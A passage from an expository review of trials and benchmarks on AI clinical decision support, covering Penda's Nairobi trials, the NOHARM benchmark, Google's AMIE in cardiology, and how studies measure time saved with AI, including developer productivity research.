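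Better notes could also explain part of the improvement. The tool prompted clinicians to write more (about 600 characters per visit by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the control group), and the reviewers saw only the notes. The reviewers could have counted an error when a clinician gave the right advice but didn't write it down. They also agreed poorly on which visits contained errors (Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better, which is not a clear difference. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

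Staff filed 12 safety reports during those ten weeks, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the AI's advice had created a new danger. Two patients died, one in each group. The AI had produced red warnings in both cases. The control group's clinician couldn't see the warnings, and it is unclear whether the other clinician saw theirs.

A later trial measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a safety event. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

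After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favours the AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.08, which slightly favours the control group. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. But an estimate that changes direction when adjusted is poor evidence of a benefit. The trial's own range for the effect is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

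The AI did improve the notes again, including the diagnoses and treatment plans that reviewers read in them. Two randomised comparisons have now found that decisions looked better with AI, but neither found that patients were healthier. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and considered 4.2% of the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This isn't comparable with the 7.8% in the earlier records, because the tool and the grading scale had both changed. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified. Clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions.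 Clinicians who followed only part of a good recommendation apparently often left out something important.

None of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial appeared to result from the AI. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones. Even if no serious harm occurs among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. With Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean up to around 250 seriously harmed patients annually.

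### Advice that is missing

Records of use contain only the cases that happened to come up, whereas a benchmark can test every model on the same cases and check for missing advice. Wu and colleagues based the NOHARM benchmark on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the action 9, for an omission, or 1, for a commission.

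Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical tools that search the clinical literature before answering. Following their advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The medical search tools made the fewest harmful errors.

For comparison, doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can only lead to errors of omission, so only about 37% of cases contained an action that would risk severe harm if left out. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, it missed such an action in roughly 20% of all cases, or more than half of the cases that had one.

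Some of the omissions in NOHARM may matter little in practice. The automatic grader, which matches each answer to the physicians' ratings, often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items involved counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. General-purpose models also did better when the prompt asked for a complete answer.

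NOHARM's overall score weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, so the weights don't mean that physicians consider one severe error as bad as 24 mild ones.

Omissions also vary between models in ways that an overall score would not show. *IatroBench* (2026) grades the harm from missing advice on a scale of 0 to 4. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 and Llama 4 averaged 2.0, while the other four models averaged 0.2 or less. Most of the benchmark's scores are based on one response each, so differences on individual scenarios are often less reliable than this one.

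Physicians have time to grade only a limited number of answers, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models instead. NOHARM already uses language models to identify which listed actions an answer contains, and on this narrower task they agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. Deciding how dangerous an action is requires more medical judgement, so a jury that does this needs a separate check against physicians.

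Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment in which 101 American physicians wrote plans for six NOHARM cases each, two with ordinary reference sources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The physicians wrote better plans with AI but still scored below the leading models working alone. As in Nairobi, much of the shortfall came from good advice that clinicians received and didn't use, since the physicians often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had added everything it suggested, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their own plans and the AI's.

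### Harm from the recommendation and from its explanation

None of these studies can show how much harm explanations cause. Penda's second tool gave a reason with every colour, and clinicians had either the whole tool or none of it, so the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the tool. NOHARM grades actions but not the reasons given for them.

One of NOHARM's cases shows why a model's reasons matter. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions, arguing that this was reasonable because she had no alternatives and wanted to continue. A busy doctor might reject the advice to repeat the drug without that argument but accept it with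 the argument. NOHARM would give the advice the same score either way.

An explanation can also do damage when the recommendation is sound. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, randomised general cardiologists to assess 107 real patients' records with or without help from AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. Cardiologists who used it reported hallucinations that were likely to be clinically important in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. If a doctor copies an invented finding into the record, the next doctor may act on it.

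O'Sullivan and colleagues came closer than most to separating the two. Heart specialists graded errors, missing content, unnecessary content and reasoning separately, without knowing which assessments had involved AMIE. Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of assessments with AMIE and 24.3% without it, and important content was missing from 17.8% with AMIE and 37.4% without it. Reasoning quality was about the same. However, the specialists graded what the cardiologists wrote, so the results show the effect of AMIE as a whole and not of its explanations.

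To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to hide it from a random half of the clinicians. The harm added by the explanation is the difference in how often the two groups act on harmful advice, plus any damage from false statements in the explanation. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison with lay people judging moles.

A trial of this kind is feasible in a clinic. Suppose 7.8% of recommendations are harmful, and clinicians follow 58% of the harmful ones with the explanation and 48% without it. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 390 harmful recommendations, and therefore nearly 5,000 consultations, in each group. Penda's last trial had almost that many patients in each group. A new trial would need somewhat more consultations because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, and somebody would have to find and grade the harmful recommendations.

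### Estimates, stopwatches and logs

Usefulness also includes making an equally good decision in less time. Researchers have measured time in three ways, and the results often disagree.

The easiest way to measure time saved is to ask users. The cardiologists in O'Sullivan and colleagues' study reported whether AMIE had saved them time, and four of the 17 trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that AI sped up their decisions. Timing people during a task is better. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, timed physicians as they diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. In routine work, software can record how long a page or a visit stays open. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* used such logs to compare how long clinicians spent reading patients' records before and after they received AI summaries.

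The clearest test of self-reports comes from programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers and compared how long the tasks took with the developers' estimates.

| Who and what | How researchers measured time | Result with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
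| Cardiologists assessing records | Self-report | Saved time in 50.5% of cases, caused delay in 18.7% |
| Developers on their own projects | Self-report afterwards | 20% less time |
| The same developers | Recorded times | 19% more time |
| Physicians diagnosing written cases | Timed sessions | 82 seconds less per case (from 195 less to 31 more) |
| Clinicians reading patients' records | System logs, before and after | 18 seconds less per visit (p = 0.22) |
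| Penda, early 2025 | System logs, randomised groups | Median visit of 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 without AI |
| Penda, later trial | Consultation times, randomised groups | Median of 11 minutes in both groups |

A task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a more cautious method for small samples and got an interval from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more. The slowdown might therefore be due to chance, but even this interval rules out a saving close to the 20% the developers believed in. The AI tools in that experiment are now old, and in a follow-up in late 2025, nine returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, although the researchers warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have affected this result. Newer tools may well save time,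 but asking people how much time they saved is still an unreliable way to measure it.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that AMIE led to faster assessments, which goes beyond their evidence. They don't report timing the cardiologists, who knew when they were using AMIE. Satisfaction is even weaker evidence of time saved. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with their AI assistant, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour.

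The timed sessions with GPT-4 are compatible with anything from a saving of three minutes per case to a loss of half a minute. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* has a better-controlled design. Each physician answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between the full record alone and the record with an AI summary. Because the questions were the same in both conditions, researchers can check whether faster physicians also missed more. However, the session stopped after 30 minutes, so the recorded saving would be too small if physicians without a summary reached the limit more often.

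Logs cover thousands of visits without disturbing anyone, but they record only what happens in the software. A record can stay open while a doctor talks to a patient, and she can check a guideline on her phone after closing the record. Some logs don't measure time. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compared developers' reports of higher productivity with the number of characters they typed, which may rise without any task finishing sooner. The study of AI summaries also lacked a control group, so the drop from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds could reflect patients with simpler problems or a quieter season.

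Penda's two studies found different effects on visit length, although the tools were almost identical. In the first study, managers pressed clinicians to resolve red warnings, and visits were 26% longer. In the later trial, Penda added no incentives, and visits were barely longer. Korom and colleagues attribute the extra minutes to clinicians responding to the AI, since the gap was largest in visits with many AI checks. This is plausible, but every correction triggers another check, so long visits will have more checks however the clinician spends the time.

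All of these comparisons are between having an AI and not having one, so they don't show whether adding an explanation to a recommendation saves time in a hospital. Marusich and colleagues did vary the explanation, but their participants were members of the public, who responded most slowly when given the most persuasive text.

### What the clock leaves out

Reading an explanation, checking it and correcting any errors all take time. Users may also spend time waiting to see whether one will appear. Penda's clinicians used to pause in case a warning was coming, so the developers added a green tick to show that the AI had found nothing.

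Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to decide a case alone. With AI, she enters the details, reads the answer and decides in five minutes, half the time. Checking the answer against a guideline takes another three minutes. In one case out of ten, she misses a mistake that later takes up half an hour of a colleague's time, which adds an average of three minutes per case. The total with AI is eleven minutes, one more than without it.

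Programming again provides the best evidence that such costs are real. According to *AI-driven Software Development* (2026), Becker and colleagues attributed the developers' slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting the AI's suggestions. *Counting the Bandages* found that developers using AI spent 5.2 minutes more per task fixing their work after a colleague had reviewed it, with an interval from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 more. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a company's data on 22,000 developers, whose individual output had grown, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents had grown several times faster. Those data have no control group and come from a company with a product to sell, but they show where finishing a task faster can create work for somebody else.

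In Korom and colleagues' study, one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, and the median visit was 3.4 minutes longer. That is roughly 48 minutes of a clinician's time per avoided error. A clinician who sees patients continuously for eight hours would see about 29 patients instead of 37. The extra time can be worthwhile, depending on how serious the avoided errors were and what happens to the eight patients who have to wait.

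A faster decision can also mean that the practitioner has stopped checking. A loan officer may spend six minutes on a file alone and two minutes when the AI gives her a recommendation and reasons. She may have saved the four minutes because the AI found the relevant figures, or because she no longer compares them with the applicant's bank statements. Since her time is the same in both cases, the bank could include some test files with wrong recommendations and record both her time and her error recovery. If she slows down on those files and catches the mistakes, the time she saves on the others is probably real. If she spends two minutes on every file and accepts the wrong recommendations too, the time saved comes from skipping checks that are part of her job.
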